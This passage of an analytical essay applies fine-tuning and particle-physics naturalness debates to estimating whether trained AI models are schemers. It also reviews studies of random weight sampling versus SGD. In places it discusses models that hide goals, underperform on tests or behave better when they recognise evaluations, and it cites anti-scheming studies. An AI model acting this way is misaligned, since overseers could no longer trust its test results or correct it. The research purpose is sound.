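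On Weisberg's assumption, a designer is equally likely to make any of the 1,000 universes with life. The probability of strict laws is again 1 in 1,000, so discovering that the laws are strict favours neither hypothesis. On White's assumption, a designer is equally likely to choose strict or lax laws and then adjusts the constants to ensure life. The probability of strict laws is then 1 in 2, and discovering them multiplies the odds of design by 500.

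Dorst and Dorst defend White's assumption by comparing the designer to a novelist writing about a hero who overcomes a challenge. Because the novelist controls the whole story, we have no reason to expect an easy challenge. But they find Weisberg's assumption plausible too, and recommend dividing one's credence between the two assumptions. In the example, someone who has only 1 percent credence in White's assumption and 99 percent in Weisberg's should think strict laws about six times as probable given design as given chance.

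The real figures are much more extreme. If only 1 in 10⁵³ settings permits life, strictness favours design as long as one's credence in White's assumption is above 2 in 10⁵³. Someone who denies that strictness favours design would have to think White's assumption less likely than a fair coin landing heads 175 times in a row.

This is a good argument that strictness favours design to some degree, but it does not establish how much. A credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ in White's assumption would by itself multiply the odds of design by about 500, and a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ by about 5 trillion. Nobody can tell such small credences apart by introspection. The argument also does not address how likely a designer would be to want life, which Dorst and Dorst settle by definition.

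### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The other main explanation of fine-tuning, that there are many universes, is also disputed. The philosopher Ian Hacking describes a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six with two dice, and concludes that there must have been many rolls earlier that evening. Hacking calls this the inverse gambler's fallacy. The chance of a double six on that roll was 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it. He thinks that inferring a long series of earlier universes from the fine-tuning of this one is the same mistake.

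Several philosophers replied that Hacking's story lacks a selection effect. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom changes it so that the gambler has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. The gambler has about a 3 percent chance of getting in if there is only one roll, and about a 94 percent chance if there are up to 100. So a gambler who knows the rule and gets in has evidence for many rolls. We resemble this gambler, because we can't find ourselves in a lifeless universe.

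White defends Hacking's point with another argument, called the this-universe objection. The existence of many universes makes it more probable that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. In 2022 Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell answered that each person's evidence is "I exist in a fine-tuned universe". They showed that three common rules for reasoning with such first-person evidence all support a multiverse.

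*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* contains a recent defence of White. It separates several facts that we learn together, including that this universe exists and that it is fine-tuned. Perhaps only the first supports a multiverse, in which case the argument does not depend on fine-tuning. The paper develops at least one way of calculating the probabilities on which White is right, though other ways may also be reasonable. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Goff extends the charge of fallacy to arguments for a multiverse that start from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast.

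### Good behaviour in training

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, of which 400 are sincere, 100 are schemers and 500 openly misbehave. The developer discards the 500 that misbehave. The remaining models all behaved well in training, and a fifth of them are schemers. The odds that a model is a schemer rather than sincere are 1 to 4 both before and after this selection.

The firing-squad reply does not change this. Developers can see the models that misbehave, so, like the bystander, they face no selection effect. But both hypotheses make good behaviour practically certain. A closer comparison would be a prisoner who knows that the marksmen missed on purpose. He can't tell from his survival whether they want to free him or sell him to someone worse, because he was equally likely to survive either way.

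The debate about strict laws has a counterpart too. Suppose again that goals are drawn evenly from 990 schemer-like goals, all of which lead to high reward, and 1,000 others, of which only 10 do. If we discovered that just one of those 1,000 leads to high reward, the odds of a schemer among successful models would rise from 99:1 to 990:1. But training may steer a model towards what it rewards, as the novelist steers the hero towards success. In that case, reducing the number of other goals that lead to high reward need not make sincerity less likely.

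### What a test can add

A test given after training is useful only if schemers and sincere models fail it at different rates. Suppose schemers fail 10 percent of the time and sincere models 1 percent. A failure then multiplies the odds of scheming by 10, while a pass lowers them by only about 9 percent, because it multiplies them by 0.90/0.99.

| Probability of scheming before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
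|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | 77% |
| 50% | 48% | 91% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Repeating the test helps if each result is independent. Someone who starts with Carlsmith's estimate of 25 percent and sees a model pass twenty such tests should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. But the average failure rate among schemers would also be 10 percent if one in ten never recognized a test and always failed, while the other nine always recognized it and passed. A schemer would then have a 90 percent chance of passing all twenty tests, compared with 82 percent for a sincere model whose failures are independent. A perfect record would therefore raise the probability of scheming from 25 to about 27 percent.

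The chance that a passing model is a schemer also depends on what the developer does after a failure. If the developer discards the model and trains another from new random weights, the first one to pass has a 23 percent chance of being a schemer, however many failed before it. If the developer trains the failed model until it passes, the model may change its motives or only learn to recognize the test. If schemers end up failing as rarely as sincere models, passing doesn't change the odds that a model is a schemer.

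### What tests of current models have found

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, published a study of this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of evaluation that differed from the training tasks.

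However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing tests. In one experimental training run, the rate at which a model's reasoning showed such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

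By early 2026 this was limiting what testers could conclude. Anthropic wrote in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but had declined to give a formal assessment because the model showed so much explicit awareness of being tested. The good results were therefore only weak evidence of sincerity. The awareness is not evidence that the model was a schemer, since a capable and sincere model might also notice that a scenario is artificial.

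Covert actions are also poor evidence of scheming in particular, because models with other faults take them too. A model may hide that it broke a rule because it has learned that reports of success earn reward, because it is imitating people who cover up mistakes, or because its instructions conflict. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being sincere, a 30 percent chance of having some other fault and a 10 percent chance of being a schemer. If faulty models and schemers both fail a test 10 percent of the time and sincere models fail it 1 percent of the time, then a model that fails has about a 13 percent chance of being sincere, a 65 percent chance of having another fault and a 22 percent chance of being a schemer. The failure makes scheming more likely, but another fault is still about three times as likely as scheming.

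The finding that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested comes closer to separating schemers from models with other faults, because a schemer would behave this way. But so would a model that had merely learned that tests penalize covert actions, and many people behave better when watched even though they have no plan to gain power. So none of these results distinguishes schemers from models with other faults. The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and left models that deliberately deceive their trainers to further research.

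Better evidence would have to show what the deception is for. A habit of chasing reward would not explain a model that gave up reward in many unrelated tasks whenever this helped it reach the same long-term goal, and did so only when it believed nobody was watching. But researchers would need to observe this in situations the model did not think were tests.

### What a designer would want and what training would produce

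The fine-tuning argument also needs an estimate of how likely a designer would be to make a universe that permits life, and critics such as Sober and Manson object that nobody can say what a designer of universes would want. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, calls this the divine psychology objection. A designer might prefer a universe with a single iron atom, or an empty one that expands forever.

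This difficulty remains even if the probability of life by chance is tiny. Donahue borrows an example in which a poker dealer gets three royal flushes in a row, each in a different suit. Any other particular series of three hands is just as improbable, but most would arouse no suspicion. We suspect the dealer because we know which hands a cheat would want. Without such knowledge, we can learn nothing about design from improbability under chance.

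Hawthorne and Isaacs, who defend the fine-tuning argument, reply that 1 in 10¹²⁰ is so small that the probability that God is interested in physics must be larger. Donahue objects that the chance of a particular person winning a lottery may also be tiny, but that gives us no reason to think God would make this person win.

Donahue accepts Barnes's point about stars that spell out a creed, but thinks it shows only that the probability is knowable in principle, and that it might still be extremely small. To show that it isn't, he relies on the usual moral argument that life has value.

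Dorst and Dorst avoid the question by defining a designer as someone intent on making life. This definition raises the likelihood of life given a designer to 1, but it correspondingly lowers the prior probability of a designer. If only one in 1,000 possible designers would want life, a designer who wants life is 1,000 times less probable than a designer of some kind.

The definition of scheming has the same effect. A schemer performs well in training by definition, so the hypothesis predicts good behaviour without any research into what AI models want. The prior must then include the probability that a model meets all three of Carlsmith's preconditions for scheming.

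The question of what successful training would produce is easier than the question about God in two respects. Developers can state their goal, although high reward does not show that they achieved it, and they can repeat the training and study the results.

Researchers face a problem more like the one about divine psychology when they interpret tests. They can't say that schemers fail a test 10 percent of the time without knowing what a schemer would do in it, and a schemer that expects a better opportunity later may do nothing wrong now. Researchers can estimate the rate by training models to have hidden goals and counting how many the test catches. Apollo Research and OpenAI used a model of this kind to check their anti-scheming training. A failure rate measured on such models is better than a guess, but it will be too high if schemers that arise unintentionally are better at hiding.

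## Naturalness in particle physics as a tested improbability argument

Researchers can measure how often a test catches models they have trained to scheme, but it is harder to check a prior probability that comes from counting goals. The cosmic fine-tuning argument is little help as a precedent, because it explains something we already know, and no later observation has shown whether the explanation is right. But particle physicists have used a similar argument to predict things nobody had observed, so we can compare their predictions with what experiments found.

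Their argument relies on naturalness. Roughly, a theory is natural if it gives the observed results without requiring large, unrelated numbers to cancel almost exactly. Physicists who rely on naturalness consider such a cancellation too improbable to be a coincidence, so they look for new particles or forces that would explain it.

### The mass of the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. According to quantum theory, particles constantly appear and vanish in empty space, and their effects on the Higgs boson change its mass. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, compares the Higgs boson to a light particle at rest in a hot gas. Collisions soon give that particle about as much energy as the particles around it. Similarly, the quantum effects should push the Higgs mass towards the highest energy at which the current theory,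 the Standard Model, still applies. If Λ is that energy, the contribution to the square of the Higgs mass is

δm² = κΛ², with κ ≈ 0.03

The observed square of the Higgs mass is the sum of this contribution and an underlying value that the theory does not fix. If the Standard Model applied all the way up to the Planck mass, about 10¹⁹ GeV, the contribution would be about 3 × 10³⁶ GeV², but the observed square is only about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV². The underlying value would have to cancel the contribution to about one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide.

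Physicists can choose an underlying value that gives the right mass, and the Standard Model then makes excellent predictions. Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, accepts that the Standard Model has no problem if nothing else exists. The problem arises if there are also much heavier particles, whose effects Λ roughly represents. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026) recalls that around 1979 the physicist Steven Weinberg privately circulated a paper arguing that another method of calculation removed the problem, but soon withdrew it. Changing the method can remove Λ from the formula, but not the effects of real heavy particles.

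The most popular solution was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' contributions to the Higgs mass cancel those of the known particles, but the cancellation becomes less complete as the partners get heavier. So if supersymmetry explains why the Higgs boson is light, the partners shouldn't be much heavier than the Higgs.

### A measure of tuning

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice used a measure of tuning to turn this reasoning into a testable prediction. It compares the relative change in a result y with the relative change in a constant x that produces it:

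c = |∂ ln y / ∂ ln x|

If c is 50, changing the constant by a hundredth of a percent changes the result by half a percent. According to *Naturalness and Naturalness Criteria* (2018), Barbieri and Giudice treated values much above 10 as fine-tuned. If y is the square of the Higgs mass and x is Λ², the formula above gives c = κΛ²/m²:

| Energy Λ at which new particles appear | Tuning c |
|---|---|
| 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) | 2 |
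| 10 TeV | 190 |
| 1,000 TeV | 1.9 million |
| Planck mass | 2 × 10³² |

On this rough calculation, c reaches 10 at about 2.3 TeV. Giudice expected a new theory to take over near 1 TeV. Craig gets about 500 GeV by requiring that the contribution not exceed the value it contributes to, but he allows that the new particles could be ten times heavier.

The threshold of 10 is a convention, and *Quantified naturalness from Bayesian statistics* (2012) calls such measures somewhat ad hoc. They can also classify a natural explanation as fine-tuned. The proton is about 10¹⁹ times lighter than the Planck mass because its mass depends exponentially on the strength of the strong nuclear force at high energies. In a simple version of that formula, c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two masses, or about 44, which is well above the threshold. Yet Craig considers the explanation of the proton's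 mass a triumph of naturalness, because it doesn't require large numbers to cancel.

### The charm quark

The usual example of success is the charm quark. In the early 1970s physicists knew of three kinds of quark, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. They knew that two forms of a particle called the neutral kaon differ in mass by only about 7 parts in 10¹⁵. With three quarks, the calculated difference grew with Λ² and stayed below the measured value only if something new appeared below about 3 GeV. Sheldon Glashow and two colleagues had already proposed a fourth quark, charm, which would cancel most of the contribution. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated that its mass was at most about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found it that year, at about 1.2 GeV.

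*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) calls this the biggest achievement of naturalness. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, says it is the only prediction from naturalness that she knows of. In other examples, physicists applied the argument after the discovery. For instance, the small mass difference between charged and neutral pions suggests that something new should appear near 850 MeV. The rho meson has a mass of 775 MeV, but physicists already knew about it when they noticed this.

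The charm estimate was also partly lucky. *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns that the formula is too uncertain for anyone to take the accuracy of the result seriously. Gaillard recalls in *Probing New Physics* that she and Lee did not know about the third pair of quarks, which physicists discovered later. The top quark, the heavier of that pair, could have spoiled the estimate, but it interacts so weakly with the lighter quarks that it hardly affects the kaon mass difference.

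Gaillard and Lee had a specific theory with one unknown mass and a formula that related this mass to a measured quantity, so they did not need a probability distribution over possible theories. They only had to guess that no other large contribution cancelled the one they calculated. Someone who counts AI goals has no comparable formula.

### The cosmological constant and the Large Hadron Collider

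The cosmological constant is the clearest failure of naturalness. Quantum effects should give empty space an energy density, and if they extend up to the Planck mass, the estimate is about 10¹²⁰ times the observed value. The top quark's contribution alone is about 10⁵³ times too large. A natural solution would require new physics at energies far below those physicists already understand well, which Craig finds hard to reconcile with existing knowledge.

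An argument from selection effects did much better than the estimate that was wrong by a factor of 10¹²⁰. Weinberg calculated that galaxies could form only if the energy density of empty space was less than about 410 times the present density of matter. Astronomers later found that it is roughly 3 times the density of matter. Weinberg's limit is loose, however, and it would be looser if the early universe could have been less smooth.

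Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, Giudice wrote that its experiments would show whether a new theory replaces the Standard Model above 1 TeV. Physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found none of the partner particles. Borrelli and Castellani report in *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) that by 2013 a growing number of physicists were asking whether there had been a naturalness problem at all. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), LHC results now imply that every known solution with new particles near the Higgs mass requires tuning, generally worse than 1 percent.

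Wells argues in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) that expecting to find supersymmetry at the LHC was "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". Physicists had asked at what mass the tuning would begin to make them uncomfortable, and answered about 1 TeV. If they had asked at what mass it would be clearly unacceptable, he thinks a reasonable answer might have been 1,000 TeV, far beyond the LHC's reach. His point about what the results rule out is fair, but it also shows how flexible the prediction was, since moving from 1 TeV to 1,000 TeV means accepting a million times more tuning on the rough formula above.

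### Hossenfelder's objection

Hossenfelder argues that physicists who call a cancellation improbable have not said what probability distribution they are using. They usually assume that constants without units are spread fairly evenly between about −1 and 1. Two numbers drawn from that distribution will rarely agree to 14 decimal places, but if the distribution were only 10⁻¹⁴ wide, differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ would be typical. The argument therefore assumes its conclusion, that constants are probably not far from 1 in size. Calling the narrow distribution itself fine-tuned would require a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on without end.

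She adds that we can observe only one set of laws, so we can't find the right distribution by collecting statistics. She has no objection to fine-tuning arguments where statistics exist, as they do for solar systems and galaxies.

Her historical example is the old argument against the view that the Earth moves around the sun. If it does, the nearer stars should appear to shift position over the year, but nobody could see such a shift. Giudice reports that ancient astronomers put Saturn about 20,000 Earth radii away and assumed the stars were not much farther. Copernicus had to put them at least 1.5 million Earth radii away, which seemed unnatural. They are actually much farther than that. His critics had assumed that distances to stars should resemble distances between planets, without knowing how either came about.

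### Bayesian replies

Fowlie (2026) replies in *It's all in your head* that these probabilities describe what we know, not a random process that set the constants. Someone who has not calculated the 10,000th binary digit of pi can reasonably give it a 50 percent chance of being 1, although the digit is fixed. This answers Wells, who holds that constants can't be improbable unless something selected them from a range of possibilities. It also answers Hossenfelder's complaint that a distribution adds unnecessary structure to a theory, since the distribution is part of the physicist's reasoning, not the theory. But this reply leaves open which distribution to use.

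To show that the choice often matters little, Fowlie compares two simplified models of the Z boson, whose mass is about 100 GeV. In the first, the mass equals an unknown constant μ. In the second, the square of the mass is Λ² − μ², where Λ is 10¹⁸ GeV. The second model gives the right mass only if μ agrees with Λ to about one part in 10³². If μ has the same logarithmic probability distribution in both models, the observed mass is about 10³² times as probable under the first.

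Fowlie then looks for priors that would remove this advantage:

- Someone could let μ range more widely in the first model, but the range would have to cover about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude as in the second.
- Someone could favour very large values of μ in both models, but both would then predict a Z boson almost as heavy as Λ, so both would fail.
- Someone could concentrate the probability for μ in the second model extremely narrowly around the value that gives the right mass.

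The first two options are plainly contrived. The third would be too if μ and Λ were unrelated, but an unknown law might link them. Fowlie's calculation therefore gives us strong reason to suspect that something explains the light Higgs boson, but much weaker reason to expect new particles near 1 TeV.

The same distinction limits what the LHC could show. *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem* (2015) separates the gap between the Higgs and Planck masses from the much smaller gap between the masses of the Higgs boson and any new particles. If a supersymmetric theory now needs tuning of one part in 1,000, while the Standard Model needs one part in 10³², the supersymmetric theory still explains the Higgs mass 10²⁹ times better. Failing to find supersymmetric partners at any collider that could be built would not overcome such a factor. The failed prediction is therefore evidence against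 physicists' judgement of where to look, and only slight evidence against the improbability argument.

Hossenfelder's reply to this kind of calculation is that supersymmetry is an additional assumption, and comparing how well two theories explain the data doesn't show how probable that assumption was to begin with. Fowlie concedes that someone could consider natural theories 10³² times less plausible in advance, which would cancel their advantage. Few people would consider supersymmetry that implausible, but the concession matters more when the advantage is small.

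### Naturalness as a guide to research

Craig defends naturalness on more practical grounds. Physicists have to decide which of many possible theories to test, and naturalness has often been a useful guide. He also thinks people discussing its record focus too much on unsolved problems and forget the many quantities that turned out to be natural. But he quotes Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken whose neck is wrung by the man who fed it every day, as a warning that past success may not continue.

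This defence doesn't need a precise probability. *Lost in Math?* (2019) distinguishes three ideas that physicists call naturalness, one of which is that the value of a fundamental constant should have some explanation. Physicists can look for an explanation without calculating how improbable the value is, but this version of naturalness doesn't predict the energy at which experiments would find one.

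*A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) compares the LHC results with the failure to detect the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The principle of relativity survived that failure in a new form. But relativity then made precise predictions that experiments confirmed, and naturalness would need a similar success for the comparison to support it.

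*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) takes a more moderate view of the failure. It argues that physicists had a reasonable expectation and should revise it because the data went against it. Many physicists spoke of a crisis, which suggests they had trusted naturalness more than their reasons justified.

### When a theory supplies the probabilities

Another test of whether probabilities are legitimate is whether a successful physical theory supplies them. The theory of gases does, since it describes the collisions that justify treating arrangements of molecules as equally likely. Physics has no similar account of how the constants got their values.

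The theory behind the Higgs calculation is enough to work out how strongly the Higgs mass depends on physics at higher energies, but a probability requires a distribution over many theories. One sense of naturalness is the expectation that physics at one scale should not depend delicately on physics at another. Fowlie cites the philosopher Porter Williams, who distinguishes this expectation from the claim that certain constants are improbable.

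An improbability argument can still be good without a theory of this kind, though. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli noted that the orbital planes of the six known planets lay within about 7 degrees of one another, roughly a thirteenth of a right angle. He calculated the probability of this happening by chance as about 1 in 13⁵, or 1 in 371,000, and concluded that it had a physical cause. He was right, although he had no good theory of how planets form. Astronomers now think that planets form in a rotating disc of gas and dust, which gives them similar orbital planes. Bernoulli's calculation gave him a good reason to reject chance, but he could not infer the specific cause from it.

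The strict counting argument for scheming relies on its count more than Bernoulli relied on his, because it uses the count to predict what training will produce. No theory of SGD yet supplies the probabilities this prediction needs, though repeated training runs could in principle provide frequencies for testing such a theory.

### What would count as a record for AI goals

Suppose the hazy forecaster who gave overfitting a probability of 70 percent always gives that much to the more numerous kind of outcome. A rival ignores the count and always says 50 percent. Each time the more numerous kind occurs, we multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Each time it doesn't, we multiply them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so one failure is only weak evidence against the first forecaster's habit. If we treat the charm quark as a success and the cosmological constant and the LHC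 as failures, the combined factor is 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.5. This is only mildly unfavourable to naturalness, and the three cases are hardly a fair sample.

To build a useful record for AI, researchers would need to run many more experiments like the one with CoinRun, in which several goals fit the training data equally well and a later test distinguishes them. Before each experiment, forecasters would have to write down how they divide up the possibilities and which kind they count as more numerous. Otherwise they could choose a division that suited the result, much as physicists could raise the acceptable mass of new particles. If the more numerous kind occurred in 14 of 20 independent experiments, the evidence would favour the hazy forecaster over the rival by about 5 to 1. If it occurred in only 8, the evidence would favour the rival by about 31 to 1.

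A forecaster who relies on simplicity or on patterns in the training data would also be worth including. If that forecaster did better than the other two, the count might be better than nothing but would no longer be the best available guide.

Even if counting arguments predict well for simple networks, they might not do so for scheming. Naturalness worked well for many particles, but the Higgs boson is the first apparently elementary particle without spin, and it lacks the symmetry that keeps quantum effects from making electrons heavy. A model that understands its training may likewise be a new kind of case, and we may learn little about it from experiments with those networks.

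Examining models of the kind Carlsmith describes would provide more direct evidence. If researchers could reliably recognize schemers, and each model independently had a 25 percent chance of being one, the probability of finding none among 20 would be about 0.3 percent. With a 5 percent chance, it would be about 36 percent. Someone who says only that scheming deserves substantial weight would therefore have to specify how much before finding no schemers among 20 models could count strongly against the claim.

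## Random sampling of neural networks

Nobody has observed universes being made, so physicists can't check how often chance produces constants that permit life. But before a neural network is trained, a computer draws its starting weights at random from a distribution that the developers chose, and researchers can repeat this draw a million times. Each function therefore has a definite probability of being computed by randomly drawn weights. Bertrand's chord problem doesn't specify which variable to draw at random, but here the software draws weights rather than functions or goals.

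Sampling parameters at random makes some functions more probable than others, even in a tiny network. For example, a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, might answer "yes" if wx + b is greater than zero and "no" otherwise. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, yes only for 1, and yes only for 0. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of 3/8, and the other two functions have 1/8 each. The constant functions are more probable because b affects both answers, which makes them agree three quarters of the time. Counting functions would give each a probability of 1/4.

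### Random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did the same with a larger network, which had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network could compute almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

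The frequencies closely followed a simple formula, in which the function ranked r-th from most to least common has a probability of about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in 3 × 10⁴⁰. Most of this range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are. All the functions that came up often were simple, meaning that a computer could greatly compress the list of their 128 answers. Drawing the weights from other standard distributions hardly changed the frequencies, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of measure.

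The probabilities fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as they do under a description-length prior. This supports Hubinger's view that more weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one. The same network generalized poorly when the researchers trained it on a complicated function, so the bias toward simplicity helps only when the function being learned is simple.

### Does SGD choose like a random draw?

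These experiments concern untrained networks. Among the functions that fit the training data, SGD might still reach each one with a quite different probability than random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. The researchers identified each function by its answers on 100 other images, so there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions that fit the training data perfectly.

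One experiment compared a million networks trained with SGD with a million samples from an approximation to random sampling. On images outside the training data, the randomly sampled functions had an average error of 1.61 percent, and those from SGD 1.88 percent. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.7 percent of the SGD results and 99.96 percent of the random ones. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, the average error would be 50 percent, and the probability of three errors or fewer would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

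Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main bias toward functions that generalize is present before training starts. Drawing random weights until a network happens to fit 10,000 images would take far too long. If each answer were a coin toss, the chance of fitting even 32 images would be 1 in 4.3 billion. They therefore used an approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried the direct method on very small training sets in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Goldstein, whose group made the poisoned networks, was a co-author. Their "Guess and Check" procedure draws weights at random until a network fits all the training examples. They found that with few examples, methods that don't use gradients reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. They proposed what researchers now call the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the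 training data, those that generalize well fill much more of the weight space than those that generalize badly.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that part of this agreement came from starting SGD with larger weights than developers normally use. They trained networks to distinguish 0s from 7s with 16 images. With Chiang's starting distribution, SGD reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8 percent. With the usual smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guessing stayed about the same. Large starting weights produce extreme outputs, so the measured error becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD almost stops there. Guessing is unaffected because scaling up all the weights in a layer doesn't change which answer these networks give.

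So SGD has a bias of its own, at least with few examples. But guessing also did far better than the 50 percent expected from counting functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to how the networks are built. It reproduced Chiang's result with a different measure of error, but the result did not hold for an "unbiased learner", an architecture designed to lack the usual bias toward simple functions.

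### Newer results with more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, the smallest of which had 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, their program repeatedly flips a few weights. It keeps an estimate for each combination, raises it at every visit, and more often rejects moves towards combinations with higher estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show the relative number of settings with each combination. Some runs took more than three weeks.

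For the smallest network on MNIST, the typical parameter setting that fits all the training images can be compared with the one SGD finds. Blind guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, since there are ten digits.

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical random fit | Test accuracy with SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
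| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The gap generally narrowed in the other networks too, and on a second data set of clothing pictures. But for the deeper network, it was slightly larger with 600 images than with 300 on both data sets. Gradient descent that used all 600 images at every step also kept a larger lead, 13.5 points, in the case shown in the table. Pakman and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Yang and colleagues, which used larger data sets and found that typical random fits often generalize as well as carefully tuned SGD or better. In one of that study's examples, the advantage of random fits disappeared for wide networks.

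Mathematicians have approached the same question with proofs. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and proves that guessing generalizes worse as width increases. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for a standard kind of network with width W and depth D. They draw weights evenly from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. If a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, then with high probability the share of new inputs that the random network gets wrong is at most of the order of

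wdWD / n

apart from constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100, D = 10 and a million examples, this expression is 1 percent.

The proof works because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. Many of the large network's weights can vary without much effect on its outputs, so the settings that compute nearly the same function as the small network fill a large volume. Settings that fit the data but generalize badly fill far less. The two proofs don't necessarily conflict, since Madhow and Wang's limit also gets weaker as W increases.

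It is now fairly clear that even a weight setting chosen completely at random from those that fit enough data should generalize, if a small network can explain the data. This answers the question raised by the overfitting parody, but a schemer would generalize in this sense too.

### How to estimate a local volume

Guessing is hopeless for a large network, but one can start from a trained network and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves in nearly the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this the network's local volume. Belrose, the critic of Carlsmith's counting argument, thus helped to develop a way of measuring the kind of space that a better version of it would have to count. The estimate has five steps:

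1. Choose a trained network, a set of inputs and a limit on how much the network's outputs may change. Scherlis and Belrose measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to all possible answers. They usually set the limit at 0.01.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of weights. Move the weights in that direction until the outputs have changed by more than the limit, and record the distance r.
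3. Repeat this for many directions, usually between 100 and 3,000.
4. Raise each distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights, take the average, and multiply it by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.
5. To get a probability instead of a volume, give each point on the way the weight that the starting distribution gives it.

With only two weights, step 4 gives an ordinary area. If r is 1 in half of the directions and 3 in the other half, the average of r² is 5, and the area is 5π. Step 5 is needed because some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image. The region is infinitely long in the directions of those weights, but its probability under the starting distribution is still finite.

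For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing weights that behave like the trained model is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is less than the chance of correctly guessing 31 million uniformly random 32-bit numbers, which is about 1 in 10 to the power of 300 million. Either training moves the weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution, or the estimate is much too low.

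The estimate is probably too low, because step 4 raises r to the power n. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which r is only 1 percent longer contributes 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using gradient information that the training software already stores to sample promising directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The method is very unlikely to overestimate a volume by much, so when two estimates for the same network differ, the larger one is nearly always better. This helps less when comparing two networks, because the method may underestimate one volume far more than the other.

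Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe two further problems with methods of this kind. Moving in straight lines misses any part of the region that lies around a bend. Doubling the weights in one layer while halving those in the next can leave the network's behaviour unchanged but may change the estimated volume. They still think the method is useful when the differences between volumes are much larger than these errors.

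### Larger volumes and better behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on image classifiers that they had poisoned to generalize badly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one. The estimate showed this difference even when they used only training images on which both networks behaved alike. For much of the training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

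Fan and colleagues confirmed that poisoned networks have smaller volumes, but they also found cases in which the network that generalized worse had the larger volume. They trained some networks on a small part of MNIST and others on much more of it, and both kinds fitted the small part. When they measured volume on that part alone, the networks trained on less data had larger volumes but did much worse on new images.

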